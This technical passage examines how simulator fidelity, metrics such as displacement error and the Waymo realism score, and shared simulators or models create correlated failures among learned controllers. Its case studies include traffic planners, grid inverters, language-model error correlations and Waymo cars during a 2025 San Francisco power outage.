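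Limiting the residual's size keeps the controller closer to one the engineer understands. Suppose the existing controller has a gain of 1 and the residual can change it by at most 0.3. Beside a neighbor with a gain of 0.8, the residual reaches its limit and lowers the learner's gain to 0.7. The table shows how many steps an error takes to fall below 1% if the residual then stays fixed.

| Neighbor's gain during operation | No residual (k = 1) | Unlimited residual (k = 0.2) | Limited residual (k = 0.7) |
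|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 21 | 1 | 7 |
| 0 (switched off) | 1 | 21 | 4 |
| 1.2 (retuned) | Error grows | 6 | 44 |

The limit on the residual helps if the neighbor switches off but hurts if it becomes stronger, so a small residual isn't automatically safe. Gao and colleagues tested a softer limit, the penalty on large corrections to their simulator. Errors fell as they raised the penalty's weight to 0.1, but above that the corrected simulator matched the recordings less well. Those tests covered errors in the physics, not the behavior of neighbors.

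Slower adaptation keeps Nη below 2 when there are many adapters, but it also slows the response to real changes. If the neighbor with a gain of 0.8 switches off, a regulator with η = 0.5 reduces the pole from 0.8 to 0.1 in three updates, while one with η = 0.1 needs about 20. RMA shows that a robot can walk well when its adaptation runs at a tenth of the policy's rate, but Kumar and colleagues chose that rate to suit a small onboard computer. The argument that slow adaptation prevents adapters from destabilizing each other therefore rests on the Nη calculation.

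*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* gives more direct evidence for retesting after a neighbor's software changes. It replaced the partner halfway through a cooking game. The full version of its method, TALENTS, adjusted, but a version without weight sharing failed to recognize the new partner and earned less for the rest of the game. Applying this result to control loops is again an inference.

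A retest also has to run for many updates. If three regulators with η = 1 start from S = 0.6 and update at every step, an initial error of 1 shrinks to about 0.5 in magnitude after three steps but grows to more than 10 after five.

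## Measuring how faithfully a simulator reproduces reactions

Most of the tests described so far took place in simulation, so their value depends on interaction fidelity, or how closely simulated reactions match real ones. Recordings alone aren't enough to measure it, because they show only how neighbors reacted to the driver or controller beside them at the time. If the recorded driver waited for a gap, the recording doesn't show what the next car would have done if the driver had pulled out.

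A neighbor model can match reality in three respects:

- **Trajectories:** the neighbor is in the same place at the same time as in the recording.
- **Statistics:** its speeds, gaps and accelerations occur about as often as they do in real life.
- **Reactions:** when the learner does something different, the neighbor changes its own action by the right amount and after the right delay.

Log replay matches a recording's trajectories and statistics perfectly, but the replayed systems don't react to the controller at all. A good score for matching trajectories or statistics is therefore weak evidence that a simulator reproduces reactions faithfully.

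### Displacement error

The usual measure of trajectories is average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between a simulated car's position and its recorded position. It is misleading when several actions would have been reasonable. Suppose drivers at a junction turn left or right equally often, and end up 20 meters apart. A model that picks a direction at random is exactly right half the time and 20 meters off otherwise, so its average error is 10 meters. A model that sends every car straight into the wall between the two roads gets the same score, because it is always 10 meters off.

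A common variant, minADE, scores only the closest of several simulation runs. This avoids penalizing a model for including a turn that the recorded driver didn't make, but it also leaves out how bad the other runs are.

### The Waymo realism score

Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, proposed a measure of statistics instead. They call simulated road users realistic if they match the full distribution of human behavior. Ideally, the score would be the average of

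−log q(recorded future | recorded past)

where q is the probability that the simulator assigns to what really happened. Lower values are better. A whole traffic scene contains too many numbers to estimate q directly, so the challenge uses nine simpler quantities. Four describe motion: speed, acceleration, and the rate at which a car turns and changes its turning. Three describe interaction: distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and collisions. The other two are distance to the road edge and leaving the road.

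By default, the simulator produces 32 eight-second versions of each scene (*UniMM*, 2025). The scoring software uses them to estimate a distribution for each quantity, then finds how likely the recorded value is under that distribution. If a car is close to its recorded speed in a quarter of the versions, that speed gets a likelihood of about 0.25. The software then weights and combines the nine results into a realism score between 0 and 1. Collisions count more heavily because they are critical to safety, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

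The realism score and displacement error can rank methods differently. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), which describes the winning entry in the first challenge, reports that the method with the lowest minADE had a lower realism score than other entries. A model with a higher realism score can also drive less competently. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model that imitates recorded traffic scored 0.755 for realism, compared with 0.725 for a policy trained by self-play with some human data, but the imitating model collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks.

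The score's main weakness for judging reactions is that one simulator moves every car, including the stand-in for the automated car. Montali and colleagues required entrants to keep the automated car's policy separate from the traffic so that someone could later replace it, but the scoring never uses a replacement that drives differently.

### ReactSim-Bench

*ReactSim-Bench* makes that replacement by giving the automated car a preset path that differs from the recording, while the simulator controls only the surrounding cars. The researchers generated paths by running a planner in busy nuPlan scenes. They removed paths that left the road, were physically impossible or stayed too close to the recording, then checked the rest by hand. The final set has 2,636 scenes. In 937 the car mainly changes its speed, in 900 its position across the road, and in 799 its direction, for example by taking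 a different turn.

The automated car's paths are meant to force the surrounding cars to react. Under log replay, at least one surrounding car collided with the automated car in 83% of scenes. The main score is the average number of surrounding cars per scene that are at fault for hitting the automated car. Log replay scored 0.98. The table shows six learned traffic models, with their displacement errors from a separate test in which each model controlled every car.

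| Traffic model | Displacement error (meters) | At-fault collisions per scene, model controls every car | At-fault collisions per scene, automated car follows a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATK | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| SMART | 0.80 | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 | 0.010 | 0.141 |
| VBD | 1.16 | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| CTG | 1.94 | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| MTR | 2.55 | 0.078 | 0.146 |

MTR and CTG are the clearest example of a less realistic model reacting better. MTR had a larger displacement error and less realistic motion than CTG, but its cars caused less than a quarter as many collisions with the automated car. The paper also cites CATK, which matched recordings better than SMART but reacted slightly worse. That difference is only about two collisions over the whole test set, so it shows little. Across all six models, lower displacement error tended to go with fewer collisions. Realism is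 therefore useful evidence about reactions, but it can't replace testing them.

The collision rates of the three most accurate models rose more than tenfold when they no longer controlled the automated car. Part of the increase comes from the deliberately difficult paths. Another likely cause is that a model controlling every car can coordinate them, so the surrounding cars never have to react to an unexpected move. Choosing new actions more often than once a second generally helped, because the simulated drivers could then respond sooner to the automated car.

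*ReactSim-Bench* measures whether surrounding cars react in safe, legal and physically possible ways, not whether they react as real drivers would. The cars could avoid many collisions by stopping whenever the automated car moved, even though that would be unrealistic. The automated car also follows its preset path whatever the others do, so the benchmark can't reveal an oscillation between two controllers that keep reacting to each other.

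### How the traffic model changes planner scores

Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, measured how much the choice of traffic model affects tests of driving software. They replaced nuPlan's Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) cars with SMART, which predicts traffic in short pieces of motion, much as a language model predicts words. They tested 13 planners and a replay of the human driver's path.

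Nearly every planner's score fell when SMART cars replaced IDM cars in the simulator. On the ordinary test set, Val14, planners that imitate people lost about 5 points on average and rule-based planners lost 2. On the harder set, Test14-hard, the imitation planners lost about 3 points and the rule-based planners lost 4.5. Several planners did better in lane changes and turns because SMART cars, unlike IDM cars, can respond to a car in the next lane.

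The traffic model also affected how much planning for other drivers' reactions seemed to help. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a planner that models those reactions with a simpler one that chooses among the same kind of candidate paths without modeling them. On 30 lane-change scenarios, modeling reactions raised the score from 84.1 to 84.5 in IDM traffic and from 63.4 to 70.0 in SMART traffic. The two comparisons used slightly different versions of the planner, so the traffic model may not explain the whole difference in gains.

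Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that testing planners in IDM traffic overestimates their performance. This conclusion depends on SMART being closer to real traffic. As evidence, they report a displacement error of 0.75 meters for SMART and 9.6 meters for IDM, and realism scores of 0.76 and 0.62. SMART's advantage in realism was largest for keeping to the road (0.86 against 0.56), smaller for interaction (0.80 against 0.72), and absent for motion. None of these figures measures how simulated drivers react to a car that departs from the recording. SMART probably reacts more like human drivers than IDM does, but nobody has shown that its reactions have the right strength or delay.

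### Two learned traffic models that disagree

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a different learned model to control the traffic, and the ranking of two planners reverses. On Test14-hard, PDM-Closed, which follows written rules, fell from 75.2 in IDM traffic to 67.3 in nuPlan-R, while PlanTF, a neural network that imitates human drivers, rose from 60.3 to 73.4. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that realistic traffic reveals the strengths of learned planners.

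The results with SMART traffic don't support that interpretation. The table also includes scores that Distelzweig and colleagues report for the same test set, with replayed traffic and with SMART. PDM-Hybrid adds a learned forecast to PDM-Closed, and Diffusion Planner is another planner trained by imitation.

| Planner | Replayed traffic | IDM | nuPlan-R | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 65.1 | 75.2 | 67.3 | 74.0 |
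| PDM-Hybrid | 66.0 | 76.1 | 67.4 | 72.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | 76.0 | 68.8 | 75.7 | 63.1 |
| PlanTF | 69.7 | 60.3 | 73.4 | 57.5 |

The nuPlan-R scores resemble those from replay, where PlanTF was already ahead. One likely reason is that only the cars that interact most with the planner are reactive in nuPlan-R, while the rest replay the recording. The human driver's recorded path scored 85.9 in nuPlan-R, compared with 68.8 in IDM traffic and 64 in SMART traffic. A fixed path can score that well only if the cars around it move much as they did in the recording. The reversal may therefore occur because nuPlan-R's traffic stays close to the recording, which suits planners that imitate recorded drivers.

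The test set also puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage because it is made up of the scenarios where PDM-Closed scored lowest. Both learned traffic models are more realistic than the IDM by their creators' measures, but a different planner scores better with each. Only a comparison with real drivers' reactions could show which result is right.

### Scores that depend on the recording

A score can also be unfair because of what it measures. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) call a measure log-coupled if changing only the recording could change a drive's score. Suppose a person drove in the left lane of an empty road, and a planner drives identically in the right lane. Both drive equally well, but a rule that penalizes distance from the recorded path lowers the planner's score. A replay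 of the human drive always gets full marks under this rule.

They tested their own planner in 150 scenes from Waymo's data, using 25 rules. On the 16 safety and traffic rules that ignore the recording, its average score was within 0.04 percentage points of the human replay's. It did worse than the replay on some individual rules, including speed limits, where it scored 2.3 points lower. On the two log-coupled rules, which depend on the recording, its average was 10.1 points lower than the replay's. The gap between the two groups of rules was larger for two simpler planners, which scored 91.5% and 91.8% on the rules that ignore the recording but 67.9% and 33.0% on the log-coupled ones.

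Hajieghrary and colleagues argue that this problem grows as simulated traffic becomes more reactive. When the other cars respond to the planner, the scene departs from the recording, and the planner may no longer be able to follow the recorded path, or it may not be sensible to do so. A log-coupled score then penalizes the planner for adapting. The argument is sound, but the experiment used only IDM traffic, so it doesn't measure how fast the penalty grows.

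They also suggest that terms tied to the recorded log partly explain the score changes in SMART and nuPlan-R traffic. That seems unlikely, because nuPlan's closed-loop score, as Hagedorn and colleagues describe it, combines progress, comfort, time to collision, collisions and staying on the road, and has no term for distance from the recorded path. The objection to log dependence applies more directly to displacement error, and to the realism score when someone uses it to judge reactions to a new maneuver.

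### Human judgment

When no recording shows the right reaction, researchers can ask people whether a simulated one looks plausible. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model that generates driving videos. The model receives a short video and a planned path for the car, estimates how nearby vehicles will respond, and generates the next 4.8 seconds of video.

Thirty-four people compared ReactDrive's videos with those of five other models. Each pair showed the same scene and the same planned maneuver, such as a lane change or a stop, and the raters didn't know which model had made which video. They completed 623 of 680 assigned comparisons and preferred ReactDrive's vehicle reactions in 598, or 96%.

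This is strong evidence that people found the reactions more plausible, but weaker evidence that the reactions were accurate. The raters also preferred ReactDrive's picture quality in 92% of comparisons, and it is hard to judge how a vehicle drives when it changes shape or suddenly appears. The result pools all five competitors, so it doesn't show how ReactDrive did against the best one. The paper reports no measure of agreement between raters, and the 623 judgments cover only 50 scenes. ReactDrive's advantage was smaller when the simulated reactions were compared with recorded ones. Its error in vehicle positions was 10% lower than the best competitor's on Waymo's data and 26% lower on nuPlan.

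A person watching a video may also miss errors in timing. ReactDrive receives the car's entire future path before it estimates the other vehicles' motion, so a simulated driver could begin to make room before the car starts its lane change. A viewer might take this for courtesy, but a planner trained on it would learn to rely on other drivers making room sooner than real drivers would.

### Response tests

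A more direct way to measure reactions is to inject a test signal, as engineers do to identify a system under feedback, and record what the neighbor does. For the two regulators, a response test would go as follows:

1. Add a small, regular oscillation to the learner's action, for example one that repeats every 40 steps.
2. Once the system has settled into the rhythm, record the voltage error x and the neighbor's action w.
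3. Divide the size of the swings in w by the size of the swings in x. This gives the neighbor's gain at that frequency.
4. Measure how far w lags behind x, which gives the delay.
5. Repeat with faster and slower oscillations, then run the same test in the simulator and compare.

The same idea works for cars on a test track. The front car varies its speed, and the engineer measures how strongly and how late the next car responds. If a car in the adjacent lane drifts back and forth instead, an IDM car has a gain of zero at every frequency, so the test would show that the formula omits any reaction to that drift. The test would also show delays caused by the software. In the tests by Hagedorn and colleagues, SMART chose new motions only every half second.

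None of the driving benchmarks described above includes a response test. A likely obstacle is that such a test requires access to real neighbors, whereas the benchmarks need only recordings.

### The same average error, opposite stability

A small example shows why the frequency matters. The real neighbor has a gain of 0.8 and reacts immediately. An engineer has two candidate models of the neighbor and a recording in which the voltage error swings slowly between 1 and −1, once every 40 steps. The strong model reacts immediately with a gain of 0.925. The late model has the correct gain of 0.8 but reacts one step late.

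On this recording, both models miss the neighbor's action by 0.08 on average. The late model does well because the error hardly changes from one step to the next. But if the error flips sign at every step, a one-step delay makes the late model push in the wrong direction. The table shows the largest miss when the error swings between 1 and −1 at different speeds.

| Error repeats every | Miss by the strong model | Miss by the late model |
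|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 8 steps | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| 2 steps | 0.13 | 1.6 |

Suppose training produces a learner with k = 1.3. Beside the real neighbor, the pole is 1 − 1.3 − 0.8 = −1.1, so the error grows by 10% at each step. The strong model correctly predicts instability, with a pole of −1.225. With the late model, the error dies out in about 40 steps, so the learner appears safe. The real error changes sign at every step, and the slow recording contains no such motion.

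### The ν-gap metric

An engineer who knows the learner's gain can check each case this way, but the gain is unknown before training. The ν-gap (nu-gap) metric, which Glenn Vinnicombe introduced in 1993, measures whether two systems are close enough that a controller designed for one will also stabilize the other.

Let P₁ and P₂ be the responses of the simulated and the real effective plant at one frequency. Each is a complex number that gives the size and timing of the swings in x when the learner's action swings by 1. The ν-gap is the largest value, over all frequencies, of

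|P₁ − P₂| / √[(1 + |P₁|²)(1 + |P₂|²)]

The gap lies between 0 and 1. Its definition also includes a condition that involves counting unstable poles, and sets the gap to 1 if the two systems fail to meet it. The systems in this example meet this condition.

The learner's stability margin in the simulator has a matching formula. It is the smallest value, over all frequencies, of

|1 + kP₁| / √[(1 + |P₁|²)(1 + k²)]

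If the learner stabilizes the simulator and this margin is larger than the ν-gap, the learner is certain to stabilize the real system too.

The strong model has a ν-gap of 0.07 from the real system and the late model has a gap of 0.61, even though their average errors on the recording are equal. A learner with k = 0.5 has a margin of 0.35 in the strong model, well above 0.07, so the guarantee holds, and the real pole is indeed −0.3. The learner with k = 1.3 appears safe in the late model, but its margin there is only 0.07, far below 0.61, so the guarantee does not apply.

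The test can also be too cautious. The learner with k = 0.5 is stable beside the real neighbor, but its margin in the late model is 0.15, which is below the gap of 0.61.

The guarantee applies only to linear systems whose behavior doesn't change over time, which excludes human drivers, neighbors that learn and regulators that react disproportionately to large errors. Engineers can still compare these neighbors' measured and simulated responses, but they can use the ν-gap only as a sign of possible problems, not as proof.

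### Rank correlation with real performance

A simulator doesn't have to reproduce every reaction if its only purpose is to choose the best of several controllers. It then has to put them in the right order. Rank correlation measures this. If d is the difference between a controller's places in two rankings of n controllers without ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. The scores that Hagedorn and colleagues and Peng and colleagues published give the following values between one kind of simulated traffic and another, with tied planners sharing a rank:

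| Test set | Traffic models | Planners | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | IDM and SMART | 13 | 0.99 |
| Test14-hard | IDM and SMART | 13 | 0.98 |
| interPlan lane changes in dense traffic | IDM and SMART | 13 | 0.44 |
| Test14-random (randomly chosen scenes) | IDM and nuPlan-R | 8 | 1.00 |
| Test14-hard | IDM and nuPlan-R | 8 | 0.71 |

In ordinary scenes, the choice of traffic model changes the planners' scores but hardly changes their ranking. The ranking is less reliable in scenes where planners have to negotiate with other cars. The figure for dense lane changes is rough because it comes from only ten scenarios.

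These correlations compare simulators with each other, and none of these studies ranks the same planners on real roads. Researchers have compared simulation with reality for robots that work alone. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues ran navigation policies in a simulator and on a real robot in a matching room. The ordinary correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, largely because the policies had learned to slide along walls, which the simulator allowed. Adjusting the simulator raised the correlation to 0.84. A driving policy that relies on IDM cars always braking could fail in a similar way, but finding out would require running several policies among real drivers.

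A perfect rank correlation does not show that any of the controllers is safe. Suppose the simulated neighbor has a gain of 0.8 and the real one has a gain of 1.9. Learners with gains of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have simulated poles of 0, −0.1 and −0.2, and real poles of −1.1, −1.2 and −1.3. The simulator ranks the three learners correctly, but all of them are unstable beside the real neighbor because their real poles have magnitudes above 1.

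## Shared simulators and errors that many controllers have in common

If three learned controllers all train beside the same wrong model of a neighboring system, choosing the best of them doesn't remove the error, even if they belong to separate companies. Teams that never exchange code can still share an error if they train their controllers with the same simulator, neighbor model or recordings, or tune them to the same benchmark.

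In driving research, a few resources appear again and again:

| Shared resource | Some of the work that uses it | Gap that users can inherit |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO (traffic simulator) | Flow; Lin and colleagues | Default drivers who all behave alike |
| IDM (neighbor model) | nuPlan; the CIRCLES training simulator; Lin and colleagues | No reaction to a car in the next lane |
| nuPlan (recordings and benchmark) | DriveMLP; ReactSim-Bench; tests of Gigaflow's policy | No driving at night or in heavy rain |
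| Waymo's recordings | The Sim Agents Challenge; Waymax; ReactDrive | Reactions only to the car that made the recording |

Karnchanachari and colleagues left night and heavy rain out of nuPlan because those conditions would have made their automatic labels less accurate. They also inferred the color of each traffic light from whether cars were moving through the intersection. At a signal without power, where drivers take turns, this method could produce red and green labels, and everyone who trained on the recordings would get the same false labels.

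A benchmark can also lead separate teams to build planners with the same flaw. Hagedorn and colleagues point out that a planner can gain points in IDM traffic by driving aggressively. Any team that keeps its highest-scoring version may therefore end up with a planner that relies on other vehicles to brake.

These examples show reuse, but not how many deployed controllers depend on any one resource. Many companies have their own simulators and recordings.

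### How correlation changes the chance of a joint failure

Suppose two controllers each fail in a fraction p of situations, and their failures have correlation ρ. The chance that both fail in the same situation is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 1%, the results are:

| | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% |
| At least one fails | 1.99% | 1.5% | 1% |

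A correlation of 0.5 between two controllers' failures makes a joint failure about 50 times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent. The correlation is roughly this high when half of each controller's failures come from a shared flaw and the other half are unrelated.

Correlation also lowers the chance that at least one controller fails, so correlated failures are slightly better than independent ones when a single failure is enough to cause an accident. They are much worse when one controller can cover for another.

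The difference grows with the number of controllers. If 100 controllers each fail in 1% of situations, an average of one fails per situation, whether or not their failures are correlated. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is also about one, so ten failures at once are very rare. But if half of each controller's failures come from a flaw they all share, all 100 fail together in 0.5% of situations.

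### Many copies of one regulator

Controllers can also fail together when none of them has a fault. If N identical regulators each have a gain of k, their corrections add up, and the pole is

1 − Nk

Errors die out only if Nk is between 0 and 2. The table compares a gain of 1, which is best for a regulator working alone, with a gain of 0.4, which is safest for neighbor gains from 0 to 1.2.

| Regulators N | Pole with k = 1 | Pole with k = 0.4 | Result with k = 0.4 |
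|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | Below 1% after 10 steps |
| 2 | −1 | 0.2 | Below 1% after 3 steps |
| 3 | −2 | −0.2 | Below 1% after 3 steps |
| 4 | −3 | −0.6 | Below 1% after 10 steps |
| 5 | −4 | −1 | Error never dies out |
| 6 | −5 | −1.4 | Error grows |

With k = 1, two regulators oscillate indefinitely and three diverge. With k = 0.4, four regulators are stable because, for each one, the other three supply a combined gain of 1.2, the top of the training range. With five regulators, the other four supply 1.6. The range covered any single neighbor the engineer expected, but the product's success put more regulators on the same system, and their combined gain exceeded the range.

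Giving the regulators different gains doesn't solve this problem. Five regulators with gains of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 also have a total gain of 2.

Diversity among controllers helps when their gains contain design errors. Suppose ten regulators should each have a gain of 0.1, for an ideal total of 1, but each gain has a normally distributed calibration error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If ten teams calibrate separately and their errors are independent, the errors mostly cancel. The total then has a standard deviation of 0.32, and the system is unstable in about 0.16% of cases. If all ten teams use the same faulty calibration, each regulator is as accurate as before, but the total has a standard deviation of 1 and the system is unstable in about 32% of cases.

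*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) describes a similar effect among farms. If many farms use the same model, an error in its recommended dose can make them all apply too much fertilizer at once. The paper assumes that the cost of the total imbalance rises with its square. If ten farms each apply 10 kilograms too much, the total is 100 kilograms and its square is 10,000. If each farm is instead equally likely to be 10 kilograms over or under, independently of the others, the squared total averages 1,000.

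### Algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field contains the same plant.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without an unexpected shock. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own ranking.

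The shared algorithm can make hiring worse, as a small example shows. Suppose one of three applicants is good, and each firm's own ranking puts that applicant first 60% of the time and otherwise second or third with equal probability. If the first firm hires someone else, the second firm, ranking independently, places the good applicant above the other remaining one 70% of the time. One of the two firms therefore hires the good applicant 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88%, of the time.

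Now suppose the algorithm puts the good applicant first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. If both firms use it, they hire the top two people on the same list, and the good applicant is one of them only 85% of the time. Yet each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the firms and has this effect.

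Later work is less pessimistic. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the common objection that a shared algorithm keeps more people out of work, arguing that the number of jobs stays the same. They accept that several independent algorithms provide more information than one equally good algorithm, but point out that a single algorithm could combine them all. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no serious risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

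The mathematics of correlated errors also applies to control, as does the value of an independent second opinion when one controller backs up another. The arguments about exclusion from jobs don't apply, because voltage regulation has no equivalent of a rejected applicant.

Combining the algorithms doesn't transfer well either. An engineer could average five regulator designs into one with a gain of 0.4, but five copies of it would still have a total gain of 2. The hiring models also lack the feedback that turns a moderate total error into a growing one.

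### Measured correlations among language models

The largest measurements of shared errors come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

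Averaging many correlated answers adds little information. If N forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth about

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. The difference is within the margin of error, so the result shows no benefit from adding copies rather than a clear loss.

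These correlations depend on what the researchers count as independent. Two unrelated models may both fail a question because it is hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the two question sets that Kim and colleagues used. When they accounted for each question's difficulty, the excess correlation shrank considerably, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

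That doesn't prove the models are independent, because the analysis estimates difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If every model shares a flaw, the questions that expose it look hard. In a separate test, Jo and colleagues trained 40 similar models of one type to predict people's incomes. The models' errors seemed uncorrelated until the researchers added other types of model for comparison.

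The percentages apply to language models answering questions and can't be used as estimates for controllers, but the same measurement problem arises with controllers. If every driving policy crashes in the same merge, the merge may be difficult, or all the policies may have trained in IDM traffic. Testing a policy trained with a different neighbor model would help distinguish the two explanations.

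### Inverters that reduced power together

The software in a solar or battery plant's inverters determines how the plant responds when the voltage or frequency suddenly changes. A plant should normally keep operating during a brief disturbance, which engineers call riding through. If many plants cut their output instead, the grid loses power when it is already under stress.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) oversees the reliability of the continent's power grids. In a report on the quality of inverter models, NERC (2025) examined ten disturbances since 2016 in which solar, wind or battery plants unexpectedly cut their output by a combined 15,000 megawatts or nearly so. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) reports that planning studies had not predicted the major events and that later simulations could not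 reproduce them. NERC's earlier *Level 2 Alert* (2023) found modeling problems for solar, batteries and wind.

NERC compared the settings that plant owners reported with those in the models used to study whole grids. The data covered 150 facilities.

| Setting | Share of facilities where the grid model matched |
|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to frequency changes | 87% |
| How strongly it responds when frequency is too high | 30% |
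| How strongly it responds when frequency is too low | 46% |
| Voltage at which it enters low-voltage ride-through | 27% |
| Voltage at which it enters high-voltage ride-through | 37% |

How strongly a plant responds to frequency plays the same role as k in the regulator example. If the model has this value wrong for most plants, it can't reliably predict their combined response.

NERC lists poor modeling and study practices as contributing causes of the disturbances, though the models didn't directly make the plants cut their output. *IBRWG Update* (2026), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, summarizes an investigation of four disturbances on the western grid in 2024. It traces them to poorly tuned controls, protection settings and firmware updates that reset the equipment, rather than to physical limits of the inverters. Better models could have revealed such problems in advance.

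Inaccurate models therefore contributed, but it is unproven that the plants shared one modeling error. Many of the mismatches could be separate record-keeping mistakes. Shared settings could plausibly explain some of the joint behavior, since five manufacturers supplied 83% of the capacity in NERC's data. NERC also warns that a firmware update can reset a plant's controls to factory defaults, which could give many plants the same unsuitable settings.

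Some losses of power, however, have no shared cause. ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026) report that ride-through failures in Texas in 2025 stayed below 500 megawatts. These failures often occurred because individual wind turbines shut down for various reasons, such as failed backup power supplies and vibration sensors.

These reports are evidence that planners can miss the joint behavior of many automated devices when the models are wrong. None of the reports concerns controllers trained in simulation, so they are not evidence that domain randomization or reinforcement learning produced the errors.

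### Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. The outage affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Several driverless Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. A witness told Fortune (2025) that five were crowding one intersection.

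Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. On the day of a large power outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the resulting delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation procedure early in its deployment, and it had worked during smaller outages.

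The size of the outage mattered because a backlog forms when requests arrive faster than remote staff can answer them. Suppose staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If cars send 30 a minute, each gets a quick answer, but if they send 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits 15 minutes. Each car's request may be sensible, but the outage makes all the cars send requests at the same time.

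Waymo says a shared procedure and a limited capacity to respond contributed to the delays. It doesn't discuss how it trained or tested the cars for an outage, so it remains unproven that a shared simulator or neighbor model was the cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted cellular networks, which could have delayed requests even if enough staff were available.

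### The case for sharing

Waymo responded with an update that gives every car more information about regional outages. A major advantage of a common design is that the company can fix a problem once for the whole fleet, though a faulty update would spread just as widely. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to find and correct if all decisions come from one algorithm.

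Common benchmarks make research results comparable. Karnchanachari and colleagues write that before nuPlan, many teams tested planners in proprietary simulators and published too little for others to reproduce their results. If every team built its own neighbor model, a better score might reflect easier traffic rather than a better planner. A public simulator also lets outsiders find its faults, as Hagedorn and colleagues did with nuPlan's IDM cars.

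Common standards can even prevent instability. If a rule cut the gain of each of the five regulators from 0.4 to 0.2, their total gain would be 1 and errors would disappear in one step. NERC similarly urges grid companies to publish the range of responses they expect from each plant, including how strongly it should react to frequency changes. It also wants owners to compare their models with measured equipment behavior and to report firmware changes. These actions are voluntary, but mandatory standards are in preparation. ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (February 2026) lists a uniform modeling framework among the proposals that federal regulators were then reviewing.

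### Testing with different models and different vendors

Training and testing with several neighbor models keeps the benefits of a shared benchmark while reducing dependence on any one model's errors. Hagedorn and colleagues released their SMART traffic so that other teams can use it in nuPlan in place of the IDM. Switching to SMART changes some planners' rankings in difficult scenes, so testing with a second model provides new information. But they also propose SMART as a new standard, and if teams use it alone, their results will depend on its errors instead of the IDM's.

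A held-out simulator is one that developers can't use for training or tuning. It can reveal an error that affects every scene in the original simulator, which nuPlan's held-out scenes can't do because they run in the same simulator. The held-out simulator also needs to differ from the original in the part that could be wrong. Suppose each simulator misses 10% of dangerous flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1% of flaws. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both simulators use IDM cars, both miss 5.5%.

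Developers could also try to train controllers that fail in different situations, though the need for accuracy may limit how much their failures can differ. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies the theoretical limits on making accurate predictors whose errors don't coincide. Controllers that fail in different situations could back each other up, but this wouldn't lower the total gain of several regulators on one line.

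Joint tests need to include as many controllers as will operate together. Suppose five vendors each build a regulator with a gain of 0.4 and test it with each competitor's regulator, one at a time. All ten pairs pass, with a pole of 0.2. When a customer installs all five, the pole is −1 and errors never decay.

Vendors may not want to reveal their control rules, but they can supply the software in compiled form so that a grid operator or test laboratory can run it without reading it. The test is useful only if the software and settings match the installed equipment, and someone has to repeat it when a vendor changes its firmware or the customer adds a sixth regulator.
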